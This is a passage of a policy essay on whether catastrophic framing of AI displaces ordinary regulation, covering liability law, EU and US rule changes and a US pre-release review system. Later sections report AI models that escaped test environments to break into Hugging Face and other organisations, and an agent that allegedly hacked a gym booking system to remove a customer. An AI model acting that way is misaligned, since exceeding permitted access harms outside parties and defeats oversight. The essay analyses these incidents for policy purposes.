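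They are even more wary of strict rules for whole fields. They call it a credible concern that existing rules for high-risk AI are so onerous that they may lead to "runaway bureaucracy". A law that labels all AI in insurance as high-risk applies the same rules to software that reads scanned forms as to software that rejects claims. A law that makes the developer of a general-purpose model responsible for risks in every setting is impossible to comply with, because the developer cannot know all the settings in advance. A law that only distinguishes full automation from everything else gives companies no reason to invent better forms of human oversight.

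Narayanan and Kapoor also want AI to spread faster where it is useful. They say this is compatible with regulation, since clear rules can speed adoption. After the Federal Aviation Administration regulated small drones in 2016, registrations rose rapidly because businesses knew what was legal. Narayanan and Kapoor object to badly drafted rules, but a lobbyist who simply wants fewer rules can quote the same passages. A legislature that fully adopted the normal technology view might well have narrower sectoral rules than it has now.

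### What they changed in 2026

The 2025 essay treated deployment as the main source of AI's benefits and risks, and it endorsed regulators' focus on how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. This position became harder to defend in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside companies' systems while their developers were still testing them.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded that September by revising several of their positions in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They said that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do and that policymakers should make this clear, which is firmer than their earlier remarks about liability's limitations. They admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated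 how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

The admission about development weakens their case for regulating use alone, because a rule on use applies too late if the harm happens before anyone outside the company has the model. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) drew this conclusion a few weeks later in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* and called for legal safeguards on AI research and testing.

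Kapoor and Narayanan maintain that much of their view has held up. They had expected dangerous abilities to emerge gradually enough for people to respond, and they count the agents' misconduct as support for this. It became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks, and society reacted fiercely. The episode is fair evidence about those agents but weaker evidence about future ones, which may be better at hiding. A fierce reaction also doesn't guarantee an effective response.

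Their new position on liability is popular, though some of its supporters have other aims. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but warns that some people on the "technolibertarian right" use liability as an argument against regulation. His example is an interview with the investor Joe Lonsdale that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, promoted. Marcus replies that liability is pointless without suitable regulation, since somebody still has to decide how the law applies to AI. Ordinary regulation might therefore also suffer if liability becomes an excuse not to have the rest of it, even if nobody believes in a machine species.

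### Critics who think AI is not normal

The AI Futures Project argued a year before these incidents that reality already contradicted the normal technology view. It said Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly in dangerous fields only because they look at the most careful users. It cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals' involvement.

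This objection matters a great deal for sectoral rules. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool goes through meetings, contracts and training, and a regulator can intervene at several points. A doctor who types a treatment plan into a general chatbot skips all of them. The figure doesn't show how often the doctors did this or how much they relied on the answers. Narayanan and Kapoor have long complained that such surveys confuse trying AI with depending on it. But even occasional use bypasses the process they credit with keeping medicine safe.

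Another of their predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, also looks less secure. By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems on Metaculus had become roughly as good as a team of professional forecasters.

### Critics who object to the word "normal"

The education writer Audrey Watters attacks the view from the opposite direction. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), she agrees that people who predict doom exaggerate what AI can do and ignore society's ability to respond. But she thinks calling AI "normal" relies on its own persuasive story, that technology always brings progress and people can only adapt. This story leaves out the companies and government agencies that chose to build AI in a particular way and benefit from it. A school that accepts AI as normal may ask how pupils can use a chatbot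 safely without first asking whether they should use one.

Narayanan and Kapoor have partly conceded the point about the label. They wrote that in an ideal world their title would have been "AI as Technology", but they did not think this would offer a clear alternative to the exceptionalism they oppose. They chose the word "normal" for its effect on readers, much as Suleyman chose "species".

Ohm considers that effect a good one, and argues in the Jotwell review that the label puts the burden of proof on people who claim that AI will be unlike any earlier technology. Yet Ohm shares some of Watters's concern about power. Ohm thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor do too little about the few companies and investors that profit from AI, and rely too much on resilience measures such as early warning systems and research grants, which don't reduce a company's market share.

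A burden of proof also makes it harder to pass a licensing law that rests on a predicted catastrophe, but it doesn't help a consumer protection bill that has plenty of evidence and too few votes.

### The exchange with Derek Thompson

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of the normal technology view but rejected its conclusion about risk. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praised the original essay as among the best and wisest writing on AI, and found that growth and employment figures so far supported it. But he argued that if the essay were wrong, and AI systems began to design better versions of themselves, this abnormal technology would justify "extraordinary" rules, under which the government could stop companies from selling products it considered too dangerous. Jack Clark has put the chance of such self-improvement by 2028 at 60 percent.

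In a reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor name three features that they think make an intervention extraordinary. It restricts people because of predicted harm, before any harm has occurred. It burdens those who are not directly responsible, such as the maker of a tool that criminals misuse. And it bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration. They treat this as a matter of degree, so a measure with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

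Most of the law on chatbots looks ordinary by this test. The Raines are suing the company that designed the product over a death that has already happened, and a court will decide the case. Some sectoral rules do less well. A medical device company must often show that its product is safe before any patient uses it, which is a precaution against predicted harm. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for well-justified precautions, and the long record of dangerous medical devices justifies this one. Still, if people use their test to oppose a licensing law for AI, a device manufacturer will probably use it to oppose the Food and Drug Administration's requirements.

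They use historical examples to show how such restrictions can go wrong. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to describe bomb-making on the internet at all. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped a crime. The US government also restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, but relented after court rulings and policy changes, and encryption later made online banking possible. They acknowledge a counterexample, which is that Americans accepted wider government surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

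The Knight First Amendment Institute reply also gives a reason, largely unrelated to species framing, for governments' neglect of resilience. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor say the US government is bad at all of this after decades of adding procedures and ways to block decisions. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, because the president can do much of it alone, and more satisfying, because the companies created the risk. When they wrote the reply, they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, audits and safe harbours, which both sides support.

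On this account, ordinary lawmaking fails first and drastic measures then take its place, which is the reverse of the crowding-out claim. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the legislature would be just as slow if people stopped calling AI a species.

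## Why ordinary rules have been delayed, weakened or dropped

Governments have retreated from AI rules they had already proposed or passed, so slow lawmaking can explain only part of the lack of regulation. Since 2025, the European Union has withdrawn a proposed law on AI liability and postponed the main duties in its AI Act, Colorado has replaced its rules on algorithmic discrimination with lighter ones, and the US government has tried to override state AI laws. Some critics think warnings of catastrophe helped AI companies get rules like these delayed, weakened or dropped.

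### The bargaining claim

Tobias Osborne, a professor of theoretical physics in Hanover, made this claim most directly in January 2026. He told Business Insider that AI companies present themselves as guardians against the end of civilisation, and that governments then treat them "like national-security actors rather than product vendors". In his view, this weakens their liability, discourages ordinary regulation, and brings them secrecy and public subsidies. He wants policymakers to apply existing product liability and duty-of-care laws to AI instead.

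American law shows why a company might prefer to be a security actor. A company that sells defective heaters to the public can expect lawsuits from people burned by them, but a military contractor that builds a defective helicopter may escape such suits. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that contractors are generally not liable for a design that follows precise government specifications, as long as they disclosed the dangers they knew about. This defence would not cover a chatbot sold to teenagers, but Osborne worries that officials will treat the whole AI industry with a similar but looser leniency.

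Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, call AI exceptionalism a "shield". They argue that because the term "AI" covers many unrelated technologies, a speaker can present them all as one unprecedented entity that existing law cannot handle, and then ask for liability waivers or more time. They say people routinely use this argument to weaken ordinary legal duties. Their example is the break-in at Hugging Face, where they think talk of rogue agents disguised OpenAI's security failures. But no regulator or court is known to have waived a duty because of that talk, and several states have used the incident against OpenAI.

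Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with cigarette makers in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. Cigarette makers answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, whereas AI executives draw attention to a harm that has not happened yet. Kayser-Bril notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a speech in September 2023, praised American companies' voluntary rules seconds later, and within months was pushing to weaken the AI Act. The sequence suggests a link, but the EU still adopted the Act in 2024 with its duties for high-risk systems in place, and the Commission did not propose postponing them until November 2025.

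OpenAI came close to requesting such a bargain in March 2025. It proposed to the White House, in its advice on AI policy, that AI developers work voluntarily with the federal government on security and get relief from state AI laws. Its main argument was the race with China. So at least one company has wanted roughly what Osborne describes. The question is whether governments have granted it and, if so, whether they did it for that reason.

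### The EU's AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive and the new Product Liability Directive on the same day in September 2022. The AI Liability Directive was meant for people who must prove that somebody was at fault, including victims of discrimination, whom the Product Liability Directive does not cover.

Suppose hiring software rejects an applicant because of her ethnic origin, and she sues the employer. Like the Product Liability Directive, the proposal would have let a court order the disclosure of evidence about the software. If she proved that the employer had ignored the developer's instructions, and it was reasonably likely that this carelessness led to the software's decision, the court would have presumed that it did and left the employer to disprove it. Without the proposed directive, she has only the help her own country's law gives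 her.

The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, and did so that October. Its stated reason was "no foreseeable agreement" on the text. Some member states had doubted that the directive was needed, and industry groups had argued that it would duplicate the Product Liability Directive and add to companies' costs. Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through the European Parliament, said that dropping it would benefit only the big technology companies.

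The announcement came in the same week as an AI summit in Paris, where the US vice president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, denied that the Commission was giving in to American pressure. Even if it was, that pressure did not come from people who feared a machine species.

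### The Digital Omnibus

The AI Act, which treats high-risk uses and general-purpose models separately, was due to take effect in stages. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, moved some of the dates:

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and education | August 2026 | December 2027 |
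| Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Duties for providers of new general-purpose models | August 2025 | unchanged |
| The Commission's power to fine those providers | August 2026 | unchanged |

At first glance, this case looks the most like crowding out. The duties closest to sectoral rules were delayed by a year or more, while the deadlines for makers of general-purpose models, including the most capable ones, did not change. As a result, a job applicant rejected by a biased system in early 2027 will not have the protection she would have had under the Act's original schedule.

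The Commission gave practical reasons for the difference. The European standards bodies had not finished the detailed technical standards that companies were supposed to follow for high-risk systems. The duties for general-purpose models affected far fewer companies, which already had an official code of practice to follow. Those duties had started before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, so they were harder to postpone than duties nobody had begun to carry out. The Commission also presented the package as a way to cut red tape and make European companies more competitive.

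In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause both the frontier rules and the ordinary ones for two years. They complained that unclear and overlapping rules were holding European companies back. They did not offer to accept one set in return for relief from the other, so the lobbying does not suggest a trade.

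Work on general-purpose AI might still have slowed ordinary regulation by taking up staff. The Commission published the code for general-purpose models in July 2025, about two months late, but it missed a February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. If the same experts worked on both, the code may have delayed the guidance. This would be institutional distraction, but there is no public evidence that it happened. Legislators were also still addressing present harms, since they used the same package to ban apps that create fake nude images of real people.

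### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 law was the broadest American attempt to regulate AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It required developers and the businesses that used their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A business using a high-risk system also had to run a risk management programme and assess the system's likely effects.

The law never took effect in that form. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations about its effect on innovation and asked legislators to revise it. They first postponed its start date from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the change removed "many important safety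 and testing requirements".

Technology companies and investors lobbied against Colorado's original law for two years, mostly citing cost and uncertainty. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department also went to court over it, and the state rewrote the law before any judge ruled.

Musk is the only visible link between this case and existential-risk narratives. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause and often warns about superintelligence, yet his company, xAI, sued to stop a law on present discrimination. That fits the critics' picture of an executive who talks about distant danger while fighting rules on ordinary harm. But Polis wanted changes from the day he signed the law, long before xAI sued, and his stated reasons had nothing to do with extinction.

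### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal law can preempt, or override, state law on the same subject. States have passed most American AI laws, so a broad preemption statute could remove many ordinary rules at once.

Congress has so far refused to block state AI regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on such regulation. That autumn, supporters tried to add a provision overriding state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) describes them as a powerful coalition of technology companies, backed by the White House's AI chief, David Sacks. The US Chamber of Commerce and Senator Ted Cruz also wanted a moratorium on state rules, S&P Global (2025) reported, and a technology trade association estimated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600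 billion.

More than 290 state lawmakers wrote to Congress opposing preemption of state AI laws, as did unions and faith leaders, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*. Congress left preemption out of the defence bill.

President Trump then acted without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funding. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever they conflicted. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law.

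Officials' stated reasons have hardly changed over time. The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025) quotes Trump's complaint that "overregulation by the States" threatened a major source of growth, and his demand for one federal standard so that China would not catch up. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, both the December order and the earlier policy plan stressed competitiveness and the burden of complying with a patchwork of state laws.

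As of early December 2026, Congress had still not enacted a statute preempting state AI laws in general, so the losses to state regulation so far are indirect. A state that depends on broadband grants may drop an AI bill, and the threat of litigation may have made Colorado more willing to accept a weaker law. Democrats take control of the House in January, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the leading bill in Congress is being rewritten to protect stronger state rules.

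### A trade that Congress considered

That bill was at first the best evidence for the bargaining claim. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. Lori Trahan agreed, and wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's new model, Mythos, had persuaded her. In June 2026 they published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. In exchange, it would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

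*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains why the draft could have greatly limited state regulation. The draft covered any state law "specifically regulating" AI development, and courts often judge such laws by their effect rather than their wording. For example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could no longer walk, because in practice the ban regulated slaughterhouses in a way that federal law did not allow. Similarly, if a state required chatbot operators to protect children, and they could comply only by having the model retrained, a court might treat the law as a rule on development.

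By this reasoning, Bullock expected the draft to override Colorado's replacement act, California's privacy rules on automated decisions, and a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have overridden several states' child-safety laws for chatbots. So a member of Congress alarmed by a dangerous model had accepted a deal that could have removed much ordinary regulation.

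People who worry about catastrophe were among those who objected to the bill. Bullock, who describes himself as "an AI safety guy", thought its frontier rules were the best yet proposed but that the bill as written would do more harm than good. One safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If fear of advanced AI made people indifferent to state law, they should have been the easiest to win over.

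Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It expressly preserves generally applicable law, rules for businesses that use AI, and protections for minors. In November, Trahan also proposed keeping state laws that are more protective than the federal one. The bill would now mostly replace state frontier rules with federal ones. For a few months, fear of a powerful model did lead lawmakers to consider trading away ordinary rules, but the fear was of hacking rather than an alien mind, and they have not made the trade.

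### Government approval before release

Osborne's description fits the system the US government built for frontier models in 2026 better than it fits any of these laws. Anthropic announced Mythos in April and at first withheld it from the public for safety reasons. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), models that can quickly find security flaws hastened the White House's shift from deregulator to gatekeeper.

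Trump invited AI executives to watch him sign an order on 21 May, but cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand, when some were already in the air. He told reporters he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks, who had already left his White House post, phoned the president that morning and warned that a voluntary review could turn into licensing. Another source told reporters that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

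Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. The cancelled draft reportedly gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The signed order allows up to 30. Developers submit models voluntarily, and the National Security Agency leads a classified process to decide which models the order covers, based on their ability to help with cyberattacks. The order expressly does not create a mandatory licence.

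On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its most advanced models. Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from its other users, so it withdrew the models from everyone for nineteen days. Two weeks into this shutdown, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It released the model widely after officials approved in July.

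Conner (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Lawfare, October), and makes the argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress). OpenAI had just watched the government take a competitor's product off the market, so a request to delay was hard to refuse, even though no single step had created a licence. The administration completed its "voluntary framework" in August and has not published it. About 100 organisations had early access that summer. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that there were no public criteria for choosing them and no way for a developer to appeal.

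Osborne correctly predicted secrecy, but he also predicted deference, which Anthropic did not receive. When the government treated the company as a security actor, it shut down its best products with almost no warning, which is harsher than anything a consumer agency has done to a chatbot company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was punishing Anthropic over an earlier dispute about military uses of its models. If so, the shutdown is better evidence of political retaliation than of fear of AI.

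### Whether the approval system replaced a product rule

The June order does not change product liability, consumer protection or sectoral rules. The Raines' lawsuit against OpenAI continued under the new system, and eight more states sued the company in October. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as concerned mainly with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Nobody had been enforcing product rules on those subjects for the order to displace.

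The order replaced an earlier frontier rule, President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that rule on his first day back in office because he thought it hindered innovation. This left the government with only voluntary testing agreements with some companies until the approval system filled the gap.

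It also gives companies no obvious protection in court, because it isn't based on a statute like the one for approved medical devices. Just Security points out that a mandatory permit would need a statute. A clause protecting approved models from lawsuits would need one too. A family suing over a death could still argue that the chatbot was defective even if the National Security Agency had examined it for hacking.

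The system could still harm ordinary regulation somewhat. De Mooy expects that companies will be able to say their models passed the government's review, and a jury might give this more weight than a test of hacking ability deserves. The administration also reportedly told the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its model assessments. Those assessments could have helped a state attorney general show that a company had exaggerated its product's safety. Both harms are plausible, but they come from keeping the reviews secret, and Congress could remove them by requiring publication.

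### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies influence the rules, or the people who enforce them, for their own benefit. In October 2025, after Jack Clark published his speech calling AI a creature, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was to blame for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. In late 2026 he repeated the charge against a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for mandatory testing.

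Amodei had answered the first accusation within days. He wrote that the California safety law Anthropic supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that harming start-ups would make no sense for a company that has tens of thousands of them as customers. This is a good answer for that law but less reassuring about licensing, because a small developer may struggle to meet a classified standard even if it pays no fee.

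Critics of species framing, such as Osborne, sometimes sound like Sacks, but Osborne thinks frightening talk leads to too little regulation of AI companies, while Sacks thinks it leads to too much. Both could be partly right if such talk produced rules for frontier AI that burdened small competitors while it weakened the liability of large companies.

Some evidence supports the first half of that combination. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large companies had seen the government's secret framework by September 2026, while most open-source developers had not. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that licensing can become a "competitive moat" around established companies.

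It is harder to believe that those companies designed the system. OpenAI said that government access reviews should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The industry had bet on Trump's hands-off approach and was "reeling" from the change, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). These objections are evidence against a bargain, but they do not rule out an advantage for incumbents, because a company can benefit from a rule it did not want.

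### Competitiveness, China and compliance costs

A simpler explanation for the retreats is that officials believed the reasons they gave. Officials in Brussels, Denver and Washington worried that regulation would cost too much, drive away investment or help foreign rivals, and they would have had these worries even if nobody had ever called AI a species.

The timing supports this explanation in the American case. Trump's allies were campaigning for preemption in the spring of 2025, about a year before Mythos gave the White House a reason to fear frontier models, so alarm about Mythos cannot have started the campaign, although it helped Obernolte find a Democratic partner.

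The same worries held back frontier rules. Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement in the name of innovation and postponed his own order because of China. Bullock writes that, before Mythos, the White House dealt with security risks from AI mainly by trying to preempt the state laws meant to address them. An opponent could dismiss even a mild, voluntary order by associating it with "doomers". If existential-risk narratives were pushing governments to favour frontier rules over ordinary ones, the frontier rules should have had some protection from these worries.

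The positions of the people involved support the same conclusion. Sacks, perhaps the most prominent official critic of frightening talk about AI, was also a leading advocate of overriding state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which works on the risks of emerging technologies, campaigned to keep those laws.

In reply to this kind of argument, an Undark article says that policymakers who come to believe AI could decide humanity's fate may conclude that their own country must build it first and that regulation would slow them down. Fear of extinction would then be one cause of the race with China rather than an alternative to it. The article notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the 2023 statement on extinction and also warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if the rules there became too burdensome.

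This is possible, and official statements cannot rule it out, since politicians do not always give their real reasons. But governments have competed over steel, aircraft and computer chips without believing that these were alive or could end the world. Trump described AI as an engine of growth when he asked Congress to override the states, and the European companies that wanted a pause complained about overlapping rules. To show that species talk led officials to delay, weaken or drop rules, a critic would need to find an official who supported an ordinary rule, came to see AI as a new kind of being, and abandoned the rule for that reason. Trahan is the closest example, but she has since moved to protect the stronger state laws.

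## What ordinary rules cannot reach

Even if species talk has never crowded out an ordinary rule, ordinary rules may not be enough. Some defenders of frightening descriptions of AI say that product liability, consumer protection and sectoral rules would not cover certain dangers, however well governments enforced them. They can point to four kinds of harm: damage larger than a company can pay for, harm that nobody can undo, harm that happens before a company has sold anything, and harm whose cause the victim cannot prove.

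Some of the best support for this comes from *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). The article argues that negligence suits should be the courts' main way of dealing with advanced AI, yet it concludes that liability alone is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

### Damage larger than a company can pay for

The threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful only as far as it has something to lose. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in a 1986 article, "The Judgment Proof Problem".

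Suppose a company worth $10 billion plans to run an AI system that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in harm, and a $50 million precaution would remove the danger. The expected harm is $100 million, so society should want the precaution. But victims cannot collect more than the $10 billion the company owns, so its expected liability is only $10 million. Buying the precaution would leave the company $40 million worse off on average, so it will decline. Letting courts award higher damages would not change its decision, because the company already stands to lose everything it owns.

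Ramakrishnan points out that some misuse or malfunction of advanced AI could bankrupt even the richest developer. Character.AI's bankruptcy leaves its claimants with a small version of this problem, though a richer company could have paid them.

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence copes with this better than strict liability does. Under strict liability, a precaution that halves the chance of a catastrophe only halves the company's expected bill. Under negligence, the same precaution might remove the whole bill, because a company that took reasonable care owes nothing. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company with $5 billion in assets, a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion, and three safety programmes. Under strict liability, the figures work out as follows:

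| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Company's expected liability | Company's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

Society does best with the comprehensive programme, which costs $190 million more than the basic one and prevents $1.8 billion of expected harm. The company picks the basic programme because that minimises its own total cost.

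If courts apply negligence and accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company can spend $50 million and owe nothing after a catastrophe. That is less than the $60 million it would face with the basic programme, so it upgrades. If courts accepted only the comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million, the company would stay with the basic one. On these figures, negligence gives the company a large enough incentive to adopt the advanced programme but not the comprehensive one, though Ramakrishnan says it gives a significant incentive to adopt either.

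Gabriel Weil, another law professor, wants courts to make companies pay for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe happens. These are risks of harm so large that neither the company nor any insurer could pay for it. When a system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a disaster, Weil would have the court add punitive damages for the risk the company took.

In an example like Shavell's, the company doesn't pay for $90 million of the expected harm. Suppose the same fault also has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a minor accident that costs $20 million. If a court would add $900 million in punitive damages after the minor accident, the company's expected liability rises by $90 million, and the $50 million precaution becomes worth its cost. The company can afford a $900 million award, so its limited wealth no longer shields it from the added liability.

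Weil's proposal works only if a minor accident happens first. It also requires a court to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, which Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can do reliably. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be lawful. A $900 million award would be 45 times the $20 million in compensation.

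Compulsory insurance is an older remedy. Under a 1957 law, operators of American nuclear plants must carry liability insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. But the law also caps their total liability, and the government still licenses and inspects the plants.

### Harm that nobody can undo

When a court orders a company to pay for a death, the money is a poor substitute for the person, but it supports the family and deters other companies. Payment could do neither after a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone or permanently ended human control, because there would be no court to order it, no family to support and no other company to deter.

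Less extreme harms have the same problem to some degree. Nobody can recall an engineered virus once it is spreading. A judge can order a company to stop before anyone gets hurt, but whoever asks for the order usually has to show that a specific injury is likely. Few outsiders could show that about a model the company won't let them examine.

Competition makes this worse. In *AI Is Not A Product*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht notes that developers in an economic or geopolitical race may feel forced to launch an unsafe system. They may decide to break the rules and accept the consequences later. A company that expects its rival to win the whole market will not worry much about a trial five years away.

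### Harm before anything is sold

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies found that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of several models, with some safeguards deliberately reduced, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that one of them was a powerful model OpenAI had not released.

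The news led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it announced, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations. It found a fourth case in August. The models were told they had no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that one of the models was an internal research model not intended for general release.

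Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures. In a later assessment, it also faulted the models for dismissing evidence that their surroundings were real and for pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they did or had any goal beyond completing the exercise.

The affected organisations had not bought a defective product, and nobody had misled them with an advertisement. Strict product liability mainly covers companies that sell or distribute products, and Ramakrishnan lists a developer's internal use of a model among the activities it may miss. Leicht makes the same complaint about product regulation generally, and Kapoor and Narayanan admitted they had neglected internal use.

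Other laws still applied, most clearly negligence, which does not require a sale. In the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, legal experts said that a victim would have to show that the company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. They added that each new incident could make the next one easier to call foreseeable. Lawfare noted that OpenAI's account did not describe the episode as negligence, but a court does not have to accept a defendant's description.

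A company that sues for negligence after a break-in may also have trouble recovering damages. American courts are generally reluctant to award them when the loss is purely financial, and much of the cost of a break-in is investigation and repair. Ramakrishnan wants courts to relax this limit when a model does something that would be serious wrongdoing if a person did it.

Laws against hacking cover financial losses but usually require intent. In *AI Gone Rogue*, a note for the law firm Ballard Spahr, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) examine the main federal anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act lets victims sue and prosecutors bring charges, and one provision covers reckless damage. They argue that a company might be reckless if it disabled a model's safeguards while leaving it some connection to the outside world. They also cite Robert Morris, whose self-copying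 program spread across university, government and military computers without further direction from him. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991.

Their argument is plausible, but the provision on reckless damage still requires the defendant to have entered the computer intentionally, and OpenAI meant its models to stay inside the test. Morris, by contrast, meant his program to enter other people's computers, even if he did not mean to crash them. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a similar gap in a 1990 computer misuse law, which predates AI agents, and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing such a system should be a crime.

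An article in Tech Policy Press proposes using the old legal category of ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Anyone who carries on such an activity is strictly liable for the harm it causes, including harm from a test run before any sale. Ramakrishnan objects that courts reserve the category for unusual activities, while powerful hacking abilities are spreading quickly among AI models. Strict liability would also penalise a developer whose model helps far more defenders than attackers.

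Victims of the 2026 incidents had several possible legal claims, and Trump's June executive order had directed federal prosecutors to prioritize AI-assisted hacking. But the order and the laws behind those claims deal with intrusions after they happen. They did not require anyone outside the companies to check that the test environments were isolated.

### Causes the victim cannot prove

A victim who wants to sue must first find out who caused the harm. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first announcement had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them, according to Cohen and colleagues. If Anthropic had not searched its records, they might never have known they had a claim. Arnold and Llerena use the Hugging Face incident to argue for stronger duties to share such information.

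Even when it is clear which system caused harm, several parties may share responsibility. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that a user in Australia asked an AI agent to get them into a fitness class that was full, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The removed customer could blame the user for a careless request, the model's developer for a weak safeguard, or the gym's software supplier for poor security. Leicht expects responsibility to become harder to assign as agents begin to work for many people at once, on instructions too vague to make the agent a proxy for any of them.

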